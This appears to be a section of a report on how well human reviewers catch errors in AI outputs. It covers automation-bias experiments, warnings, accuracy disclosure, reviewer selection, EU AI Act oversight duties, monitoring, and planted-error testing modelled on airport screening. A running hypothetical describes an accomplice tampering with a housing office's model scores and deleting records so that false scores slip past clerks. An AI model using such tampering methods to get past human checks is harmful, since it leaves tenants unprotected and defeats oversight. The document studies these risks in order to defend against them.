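Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave people a task that they could do almost perfectly without help. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells, presented as tissue samples, and judged which colour was more common. The answer determined whether the patient had a fictitious disease. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong for the ten samples that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right for the other 50.

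In the second of three experiments, with 199 people, those working alone misclassified 6% of these ten samples, while those with the AI misclassified 35%. There were only two possible answers, so each error by an assisted participant matched the AI's wrong advice. The catch rate was therefore 65%, compared with an unaided baseline of 94%. People followed the wrong advice more often on the last five samples than on the first five, yet 58% of the assisted participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice.

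The bad advice kept affecting people after the researchers switched the AI off. Participants who had used the AI then misclassified 18% of the same type of sample, compared with 5% for participants who had never used it. Those who had used it also leaned towards its mistaken answer on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which neither answer was right. Vicente and Matute think these participants may have learned the AI's rule, or may have needed time to start looking closely again.

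In the third experiment, people did the task alone before working with the AI, but this did not make them better at resisting it. They misclassified 7% of these samples without the AI and then 37% with it, so practising alone first may offer little protection.

If the landlord's script had lowered the scores of vague complaints for six months, clerks might continue to treat such complaints as harmless even after engineers removed the script. The office should therefore show clerks which scores were false and check their later decisions on similar complaints.

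*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the same task to test whether a message at the start would help. In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. The true error rate was 16.7%. In the other two experiments, the message was a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased.

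| Experiment | Message | Errors where the AI gave wrong advice | Errors on the same type of sample after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | None | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

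(The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.)

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy. The first experiment gives only weak support for this, because the difference between the two wordings was far from statistically significant. They also describe an earlier study by Kim and Song, in which people accepted less advice after reading either figure and the wording made no difference. An office that publishes one of these figures can choose the error rate without any disadvantage, but the wording alone probably won't help much.

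The second and third experiments used the same warning, which cut errors by about 13 percentage points in one and by 3 in the other, where the difference was not significant. In the pooled data, people made errors about 24% of the time with the warning and 32% without it. In the third experiment, people who had both the warning and the AI still made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked alone.

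The warning may also have reduced the errors that people carried over from using the AI. In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had it, while the warned group did not. This evidence is only suggestive, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

Warnings did not noticeably increase false alarms. In the second experiment, people rejected correct advice on the hardest of the other samples about 6% of the time, with or without the warning. But the task was so easy that they had little reason to doubt correct advice. Warnings could do more damage when reviewers can't easily check the answer. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

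The participants don't seem to have needed a warning to persuade them that checking was worthwhile. In the first experiment, those who received no message estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the truth than either of the other groups, but they still followed wrong advice more than the others did. They knew roughly how often the AI erred, but not on which samples. All of its errors fell on one type of sample, so a message naming that type would probably have helped more than one giving a percentage.

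The housing office could warn clerks about known weaknesses, for example that the model often underrates complaints about heating, but not about an attack that nobody has discovered. Even a specific warning may not be enough when the evidence is false. In the CT-scan experiment by Mirsky and colleagues, radiologists still misdiagnosed most of the altered scans after learning of the tampering. A warning takes almost no effort and is worth giving, but the office should not rely on it until it has tested whether warnings help its own clerks.

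### Publishing the AI's accuracy

People can't adjust well to a poor system if they think it is a good one. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether telling people a system's accuracy would help. Each of the 545 participants read five transcripts from a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Participants guessed who the real person was in each transcript. They then saw an AI's guess for each one and could switch to it.

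The guesses came from GPT-4, now an old model. The researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. About half the participants learned its accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change from people's own accuracy, hidden | Change, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
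| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | About +10 points | About +10 points |

When people didn't know the AI's accuracy, they switched to its answer about equally often whether it was good or bad. On average, they expected it to be right about 60% of the time. Telling them the accuracy reduced switching when the AI was worse than that and made no significant difference when it matched their expectation. Disclosing accuracy therefore seems to help people resist a poor AI without discouraging them from following a good one.

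Disclosure's effect on accuracy is less certain than the fall in switching. With the worst AI, people's final answers were right 26% of the time when its accuracy was hidden and 25% when it was disclosed. Disclosure appears to help only when each group's final answers are compared with its own first guesses, which were right about 31% of the time when accuracy was hidden and 25% when it was disclosed. The group not told the AI's accuracy happened to start with more right answers, so it had more of them to lose by switching.

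The worst AI was right 20% of the time, compared with 33% for picking a contestant at random. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy still switched to its answer on 14% of transcripts.

Bhattacharya and colleagues measured how often people switched, but didn't separately measure how often they rejected wrong guesses and right ones, so their experiment doesn't provide a catch rate. It does suggest publishing an accuracy figure when reviewers are likely to overestimate the system.

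A published accuracy figure can also mislead people, because it describes the system as it was when last measured. In the heart-sound experiment, the advertised accuracy may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the failing AI. A system's excellent record helps an attacker who tampers with it.

The housing office should therefore calculate accuracy from the scores that clerks saw, and update the figure often. If it used the scores in the model's log, the script that turns 17 into 4 would have no effect on the published figure. Clerks would also learn more from separate figures for detailed and vague complaints than from one average, since a model can be accurate overall but poor on the cases an attacker would choose.

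### Labelling an output as AI-generated

Some organisations might hope that an "AI-generated" label will make reviewers more careful. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested the effect of such a label on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and then gave their own mark. The exercises were the same, but the 5 came from a colleague for about half of the teachers and from an AI grading system for the others.

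The mark of 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were right and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right and the fair mark was 2. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark without knowing the subject.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

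| Version | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought an AI had made it. The headline figure of 22% is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The unadjusted difference is 0.20, or about 14%. The label made no clear difference for lenient marks, but the interval is wide enough to include a fairly large effect in either direction.

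The 22% refers to how far the average mark was from the fair one, not to how many fewer teachers corrected the error. *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's account of the experiment, instead describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction. The experiment also can't show whether the label caused false alarms, because no teacher saw a correct mark.

The teachers did badly with both labels, although the list made the right answer easy to find. Even when the mark was labelled as a colleague's, their own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one in the harsh version and 1.9 points in the lenient version. Much of the problem therefore comes from seeing somebody else's mark first, whatever its source.

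Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness from an AI as a sign of competence. This explanation is doubtful. The teachers rated the AI's ability only after giving their own mark, so they could have used the rating to justify that mark. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions.

The experiment had no group that saw an unlabelled mark, so it doesn't show whether hiding the source would help. A clerk who doesn't know that a score comes from a model also can't report that the model is faulty. The more useful lesson for an office is that labelling the source is not a safeguard. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told the university that reviewers need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing a training programme on that basis but has not yet reported whether it works.

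### Explaining the output

An explanation could expose an error by giving the reviewer something to check. If the screen shows that a score of 4 is based on "no fire-brigade visits", a clerk who remembers two visits will know that something is wrong. But a reviewer may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is sound and not check it.

Vicente and Matute describe earlier studies in which explanations helped people and others in which explanations made people rely on the AI even more. They also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. But joint performance doesn't measure the catch rate. If explanations made people accept more of everything, they could help on sound outputs, do harm on wrong ones and leave the average unchanged.

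Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which misleading explanations lowered people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

Deliberate attacks have produced similar results. Li and Yin's altered explanations, for example, made people's decisions less fair. In the heating study, however, a chart helped two people discover a false energy price, because they could compare it with the room temperature.

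An explanation is therefore most useful when it states a fact that the reviewer can check elsewhere. "Two visits, 3 March and 9 May" is better than "low historical risk", because the clerk can ask the fire brigade about those dates. If the clerk has no other source, or no time to consult it, a list of facts does not help and may make a false score more convincing.

### Choosing reviewers by skill

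People differ so much in some tasks that choosing the right reviewer could matter more than anything on the screen. For example, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports that the average person makes errors in 10–30% of comparisons between two photographs of unfamiliar faces, while some people make almost none and others barely do better than guessing. Training improves this ability very little, which makes selecting reviewers for it more attractive.

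In their own experiment, 160 people compared 40 pairs of faces unaided and another 40 with a simulated recognition system that was right 95% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3% with the system, still below the system's own accuracy. People who did well without the system tended to do well with it, but the correlation was only 0.37, so unaided skill accounts for about 14% of the variation in assisted accuracy.

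One reason may be that skilled people still defer to the system. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) used a face recognition system made to err only on pairs that more than 89% of people judged correctly alone. Participants often left these errors uncorrected, and they also overruled many correct decisions. Similarly, the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study did as well as the experts until an AI misled them.

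CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study by Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), *The influence of face recognition ability and race*. The researchers gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and found that the highest scorers agreed most with algorithms about which faces look alike. One would expect this if both are usually right, so it doesn't show that the highest scorers catch more of an algorithm's errors. They might even find the same misleading pairs convincing. Dobolyi argues that an organisation needs "a measure of how good a person is at this task".

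People's opinion of their own ability is a poor substitute for such a measure. In the experiment by Carragher and colleagues, participants' confidence in their ability to match faces, either before or after the unaided part of the test, had no significant relationship with their accuracy.

### Choosing reviewers by attitude

Asking people what they think of AI would be a cheaper method. A week before the emissions-table experiment, Beck and colleagues surveyed some of the participants about AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes later accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Attitudes also predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

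Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had completed the survey. The other 1,554 performed much like the participants with favourable attitudes, which suggests that an organisation hiring from the same website would mostly get reviewers who accept too much.

Carragher and colleagues found the opposite. Before using the face recognition system, participants said whether they trusted it. The 130 who trusted it gained a median of 10 percentage points in accuracy from its help, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. People who thought the system was better than they were at matching faces also gained more than those who thought themselves better.

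The two results are compatible because the systems had very different error rates. In the emissions experiment, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a habit of rejecting figures helped. The face recognition system was wrong on two of 40 pairs, so people did better if they tended to accept its answers.

The two clerks in the signal detection example are equally sensitive, but the less suspicious one catches 60% of altered scores and rejects 10% of sound ones, while the more suspicious one catches 90% and rejects 40%.

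| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accuracy of the less suspicious clerk | Accuracy of the more suspicious clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 7, as in the emissions experiment | 73% | 77% |
| 5%, as in the face-matching experiment | 88.5% | 61.5% |

The more suspicious clerk does better only when more than half of the outputs are wrong. A difference in willingness to reject outputs could therefore produce both findings, even if sceptics and trusting people were equally able to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Beck and colleagues did not calculate d', which measures that ability, for the two groups, so their sceptics may also have been better at this. Carragher and colleagues did calculate d', but for telling matching faces from different ones, not for telling the system's errors from its correct answers.

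An office that wants more rejections can ask its current clerks to be more suspicious, which is simpler than hiring sceptics. Selecting clerks is worthwhile if it finds people with higher sensitivity. Carragher and colleagues found a few participants who got every pair right with the system's help, accepting all 38 of its correct answers and rejecting both of its errors. Because each participant saw only two errors, some of these may have been lucky.

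Reviewers who are equally accurate can also make different mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compares "super-recognizers", who have exceptional natural ability, with trained forensic examiners. Both groups were about as accurate as the best software. But the super-recognizers worked fast, leaned towards answering "same person" and were extremely confident when they wrongly identified someone. The examiners worked slowly and didn't lean that way. If the software proposes matches and the main danger is a false match, an examiner looks like the safer choice, although the comparison didn't test either group on correcting the software.

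Background is a weak basis for choosing who checks AI outputs. In the grading experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on how teachers corrected harsh marks if they were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect among the others. Monash Business School describes the younger, postgraduate and technologically confident teachers as least likely to challenge the AI, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution about group differences because some of the intervals overlap. General doubt about AI is also not enough to stop people from accepting its errors. The teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, yet they left more of a harsh error in place when an AI had supposedly made it.

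The housing office should therefore select clerks with a work sample. It could give candidates old complaints with the model's scores, alter some of those scores, and calculate d' and c for each candidate. The best results on a short test will be partly due to luck, so the office should test the top candidates again before relying on the ranking.

### Comparing the measures

An office with little money could start by telling clerks about the model's known weaknesses and its current error rate. If clerks still miss too many false scores, the office can use their unaided baseline to tell whether they need help using the score or need better evidence and knowledge, which a warning can't supply. The office should measure catch rates and false alarms before and after any change, and preferably introduce the change to a randomly chosen half of the clerks first.

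In the last column of the table, "yes" means that researchers imitated an attacker. Planted errors alone don't count.

| Measure | Effect on wrong outputs | Effect on sound outputs | Strength of evidence | Tried against tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning about AI errors | Fewer followed in one experiment (17% against 30%), little change in another (32% against 35%) | No clear change | Moderate: randomized, but an easy task without professionals | No |
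| Warning about a specific attack | Most altered CT scans still misdiagnosed | Not compared | Weak: three radiologists | Yes |
| Publishing the AI's accuracy | Less switching to a poor AI's answers (14% against 22%) | No significant change in the use of a good AI | Moderate for switching, weak for accuracy | No |
| "AI" label instead of "colleague" | Harsh errors corrected less, no clear change for lenient ones | Not measured | Moderate: large randomized experiment, one country | No |
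| Explanations | Mixed | Mixed | Many studies with conflicting results | Yes: altered explanations made decisions less fair |
| Choosing people skilled at the task | Probably more caught | Probably fewer rejected | Weak: based on overall accuracy | No |
| Choosing sceptics | Fewer accepted | More rejected | Weak: correlational | No |
| Training on altered images | 49% of fakes identified, against 46% before | 78% of real images recognised, against 83% before | Weak: five readers, no comparison group | Yes |
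| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | No clear benefit, possibly harmful | No clear benefit | Weak: small groups | No |
| Candidate answers from a model | Accuracy fell from 37% to 21% | Accuracy rose by 7 points | Moderate: large but observational | No |
| Small bonus for accuracy | No clear change | No clear change | Moderate for small bonuses, weak for larger ones | No |

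## Deciding how much protection the human check provides

A catch rate covers only the outputs that reviewers look at. To estimate how many wrong outputs the whole check corrects, an office must also count the wrong outputs that nobody reviews and those that reviewers doubt but leave in place or replace with another wrong answer.

As an illustration with invented rates, suppose the housing clerks review half of all scores and let the rest through. They notice 60% of the wrong scores they review, override 80% of those they notice, and enter the right score in 90% of those overrides. The share of wrong scores that the check corrects is

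0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216, or about 22%.

Out of 1,000 wrong scores, 500 reach a clerk. The clerks notice 300 of these, override 240 and correct 216.

Each rate must be a share of the cases that got through the previous step. The calculation also leaves out clerks who override a wrong score without noticing the error, as some physicians apparently did in the heart-sound experiment. An office that has planted errors can avoid both problems by multiplying the share of scores that clerks review by the share of planted errors they corrected.

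The separate rates still help show what to improve. If clerks noticed every wrong score they reviewed, they would correct 36% of all wrong scores. If they instead reviewed every score, they would correct 43%, assuming they stayed as careful with twice as many files.

An attacker can push the figure far below 22%. If clerks notice only 20% of false scores on vague complaints, they will correct just 7% of the false scores when an accomplice targets those complaints. An accomplice who knows which half of the files the clerks skip can avoid the check entirely. The office can prevent this by choosing files for review at random, after the scores have reached the screen.

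However, the 22% leaves out the value of a report that stops an attack. Suppose clerks report one in ten of the wrong scores they notice. Each altered score has a 3% chance of leading to a report (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1). If a script alters 50 scores and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one report is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. A small increase in reporting could therefore protect more tenants than a large increase in correction, as long as somebody opens the log when a report arrives.

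### The cost of overriding sound outputs

Now suppose that 100 of 10,000 scores are wrong. The clerks correct about 22 of them. They also review 4,950 accurate scores, and if they override just 2% of those, they introduce 99 new errors, more than four for each one they correct.

Such a check lowers overall accuracy but may still be worth having. Leaving aside the clerks' time, it does more good than harm if the benefit of correcting a wrong score is more than about 4.6 times the harm of spoiling a sound one (99 ÷ 21.6). A missed gas leak is easily that much worse than a wasted inspection. But a clerk who lowers a sound score of 17 may cause a missed gas leak, so the office should count the sound scores that clerks raise separately from those they lower.

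### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a second clerk reads the same files and also notices 60% of wrong scores, and the office acts if either clerk objects. If their misses are independent, both clerks miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the wrong scores, so together they notice 84%. If the second clerk notices only a fifth of the wrong scores the first missed, they notice 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 68% together. With the other rates unchanged, the check corrects 30% of all wrong scores in the first case and 24% in the second, compared with 22% for one clerk.

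Two clerks miss some of the same errors partly because some errors are hard for everybody to notice. For example, if each clerk notices 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each, each clerk notices 60% on average. Even if neither influences the other, the pair notices 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones. That averages 75%, compared with 84% if every error were equally hard to notice. If an attacker tampers only with hard cases, the pair notices 51% of the errors.

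A shared AI suggestion probably increases the overlap. Schlicker and colleagues describe AI outputs as anchors, which can lead people to look for evidence that confirms the first answer they see. Two clerks who see a 4 start from the same wrong number and may look for the same signs that a complaint is harmless. If someone has deleted the fire-brigade visits, both clerks also lack that evidence. A second clerk who can see that a colleague approved the 4 has one more reason to accept it.

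The second clerk should therefore record a judgement without seeing the AI's score or the first clerk's decision, preferably using a different source, such as a call to the tenant. Someone else can then compare the two judgements. If the second clerk made the comparison, the clerk might abandon a right answer, as physicians did in the heart-sound experiment.

To measure the overlap, the office can give both clerks the same planted errors and calculate what share of the first clerk's misses the second catches. If the first clerk misses 40 of 100, the second should catch about 24 of those 40 if their misses are independent, but only eight in the pessimistic case.

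The second clerk also adds false alarms. If each clerk independently objects to 10% of sound scores, at least one of them objects to 19%.

### Better than the AI, or no worse than the person?

Schlicker and colleagues' two standards for successful oversight answer different practical questions. Whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone shows whether to keep the person. Whether they do no worse than the person alone shows whether to keep the AI. A check can pass either test and fail the other, as these invented accuracy rates show:

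| | Ordinary day | Day of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 0% |
| Person alone | 75% | 75% |
| Person with AI | 90% | 50% |

When the AI is working normally, a person and the AI together do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The order reverses during an attack, when the pair does better than the AI but worse than the person would alone. The heart-sound experiment had a similar pattern, so an office that only checked whether the pair beat the AI would have judged its oversight a success during the block in which every recommendation was wrong.

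The standards can agree when accuracy is averaged over a longer period. At the rates in the table, the person and AI together have the best average accuracy if attacks affect between about 9% and 37% of days. Below that range the AI alone is more accurate, and above it the person alone is.

On accuracy alone, the human check is worth keeping only if attacks occur on at least 9% of days, and few offices will face that many. But accuracy treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error during an attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the check is worth keeping once attacks affect about 1% of days. Like insurance, it brings a small loss on most days and a large gain on a few. Its value depends on the 50% in the table, which an office can estimate only by testing its reviewers with errors like an attacker's.

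### What EU law asks

According to the European Commission's text, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it sets no minimum catch rate. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them into the system or identifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

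Awareness is a weak requirement, since warnings about AI errors clearly helped in one experiment and hardly helped in another. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) describes an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing automation bias. This matters because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many files a clerk has to finish in a day.

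For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the article requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. Either person can therefore block a false match, as in the example with two clerks, and the benefit depends on how often they miss the same false matches. The rule can't help when the system misses a match, because nobody has anything to verify. It also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

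These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July to delay them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products under EU safety law.

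### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 policies of this kind and argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies ask of them, and some of their overrides make decisions worse. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, give a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm to the person who operates the system.

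Green proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the system. He doesn't conclude that agencies should simply remove the human.

Many experiments provide evidence of the first flaw, but the Allegheny hotline is a partial exception. Its call workers had good information and the freedom to disagree, and they made sensible decisions despite thousands of wrong scores. What people can do evidently depends on their working conditions, which a policy can change. But these workers never discovered the glitch, so their example doesn't justify a rule that relies on reviewers to detect malfunctions.

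Accountability is another reason to keep a person in the decision. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary by two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They point out that clinical trials and guidelines reflect the populations researchers have studied, while real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. Good care may therefore mean departing from the technically correct answer, and somebody must be accountable for that choice. They expect a clinician who is accountable for the result, and who may see the patient again, to weigh the options differently from an AI system, which faces no consequences.

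This argument doesn't show that accountable people catch more errors. Parsons and Rodman also add a condition that fits Green's criticism, saying that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. A clerk who approves 300 scores a day without opening a file can take the blame for a missed hazard, but isn't exercising any judgement. Green's case is therefore strongest against rules that appoint a reviewer and require nothing more, and much weaker against a check with measured results, which is close to what he asks agencies to provide.

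### When the AI is better than the reviewer

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in the JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that once AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people working with AI. Having a person correct the AI's errors would then probably make care worse.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better. It also cites a review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone. The essay gives two reasons to expect this: algorithm aversion, which is strongest among experts, and the loss of skill in physicians who rely on AI.

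Some results in earlier sections support the same conclusion. The ear specialists who rejected an AI's prediction were usually wrong, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a recent model would do better alone than with people making the final decisions.

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Robert Wachter, a physician who wrote a book on AI in health care, agrees with the essay that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he thinks the essay neglects what physicians contribute beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment, and how much patients value it. He also doubts that AI can get the right facts from patients, and cites a study in which AI did much worse when laypeople described the case.

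Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in the same post that the laypeople in that study were describing somebody else's symptoms. They prefer a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI chatted with the patient and then recommended treatment. The physicians saw the patient and had access to the AI's recommendations, but made worse recommendations themselves. Real visits are better evidence than simulated cases, although the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations.

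Better recommendations may also fail to make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. The tool supported clinicians, so the trial didn't test AI working alone, but it does show why comparing recommendations can't settle which kind of care is best.

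In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says physicians have to be in the loop and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He is appealing to patients' preferences, which matter but don't show that a doctor's check makes treatment safer.

The essay's argument holds only if the AI is consistently better, and I think the strongest reply is that this condition can fail without warning. Tampering and malfunctions break it, and so can a patient unlike any in the AI's training data. Medical Economics reports that the essay itself acknowledges unpredictable AI behaviour in adversarial tests, and a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with unusual features. A physician at the bedside can also see and examine the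 patient, and an attacker who has altered the AI's recommendation can't alter what the physician observes.

This reply justifies keeping a person only where the person would catch the fault. The radiologists who examined altered CT scans gave almost every scan the diagnosis an attacker would have wanted, so they would have provided little protection. If physicians do lose skill, they will provide even less.

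Two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to look for independent replications, but it doesn't account for results like those for the ear specialists, whose data came from elsewhere.

### Monitoring the whole system

People can provide some protection without reviewing every case. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and AI developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can track shifts in how common a diagnosis is or the results for particular groups of patients.

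Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 15% of the housing office's complaints about one landlord's buildings normally score 15 or more. Out of 200 complaints in a quarter, about 30 should reach that level, but only 12 do. Random variation would usually keep the number between 20 and 40, so 12 is worth investigating. If twenty clerks had each handled ten of these complaints, each would have seen about one high score instead of one or two, and none would have had reason to be suspicious.

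Monitoring has the opposite weakness to case review. If the accomplice changes a single score, the count falls from 30 to 29 and looks normal, but a clerk who opens that file might notice the change. A drop can also have an innocent cause, such as repairs to the buildings, so somebody still has to open some of the files to explain it.

The office should track clerks' decisions as well as the scores. If overrides suddenly double for one type of complaint, several clerks may have independently noticed something that none of them thought worth reporting. Whoever runs the monitoring should keep the comparison data inaccessible to anyone who can change the scores, because an attacker who can edit last year's figures can make this year's look normal.

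EU law also requires checks at this level. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that providers of high-risk AI systems must still have a system and a plan for monitoring their products after sale. The Omnibus replaced a mandatory template for the plan with guidance, which the Commission must issue by 2 September 2027.

### Repeating the test, as airports do

Airport baggage screening is the established model for routinely planting errors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the method when the US aviation regulator was introducing it at checkpoints. Airports usually plant weapons in the images of 1% to 4% of bags. If a screener spots one, the system immediately shows that it was planted, and the screener examines the bag again without it. If the suspicious item wasn't planted, staff search the bag.

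Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images depending on the period.

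An office can plan its own numbers with the formula that fitted the airport's data. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Tripling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to about 0.88. A housing clerk who sees 20 scores a day will see 2,400 in 120 working days, or about half a year. If 3% of them are planted errors, the clerk will see 72, which is probably too few to rank clerks fairly. The office can still pool the results from all clerks to estimate its overall catch rate.

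Buser and colleagues also compared screeners' results on planted images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who did better on planted images also did better on the covert tests, so the planted images did measure some of the ability to find real items. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so an office should expect its catch rate on planted errors to overstate its protection.

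Unrealistic images may be a small part of the reason. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one planted image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Familiarity may also help screeners. The average catch rate rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They advise replacing more images, starting with the easiest, when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

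The airport's records had no usable false alarm rate because they gave only a total for rejected bags without planted images, and screeners had rejected many of those for good reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. The housing office can measure its own false alarm rate by mixing in complaints whose scores it knows to be sound.

Immediate feedback can falsely reassure people. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that nothing was planted. Similarly, a clerk who objects to a score and learns that it wasn't a test might conclude that the score is right. The office should treat the objection as a sign of a possible real fault and have someone check the log.

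Planted scores test only the clerks, so the office also needs its own covert tests. With management's permission, an outsider could create a fictitious complaint, delete the fire-brigade visits from the record and lower the score. This would show whether a clerk consults a source outside the system, whether a report reaches someone who can investigate it, and how long the investigation takes. The office can run such a test once or twice a year and keep planting errors between tests. Every six months, it can update the protection estimate with the new rates and the share of scores that clerks reviewed, since a growing workload can reduce protection even if the catch rate stays the same.
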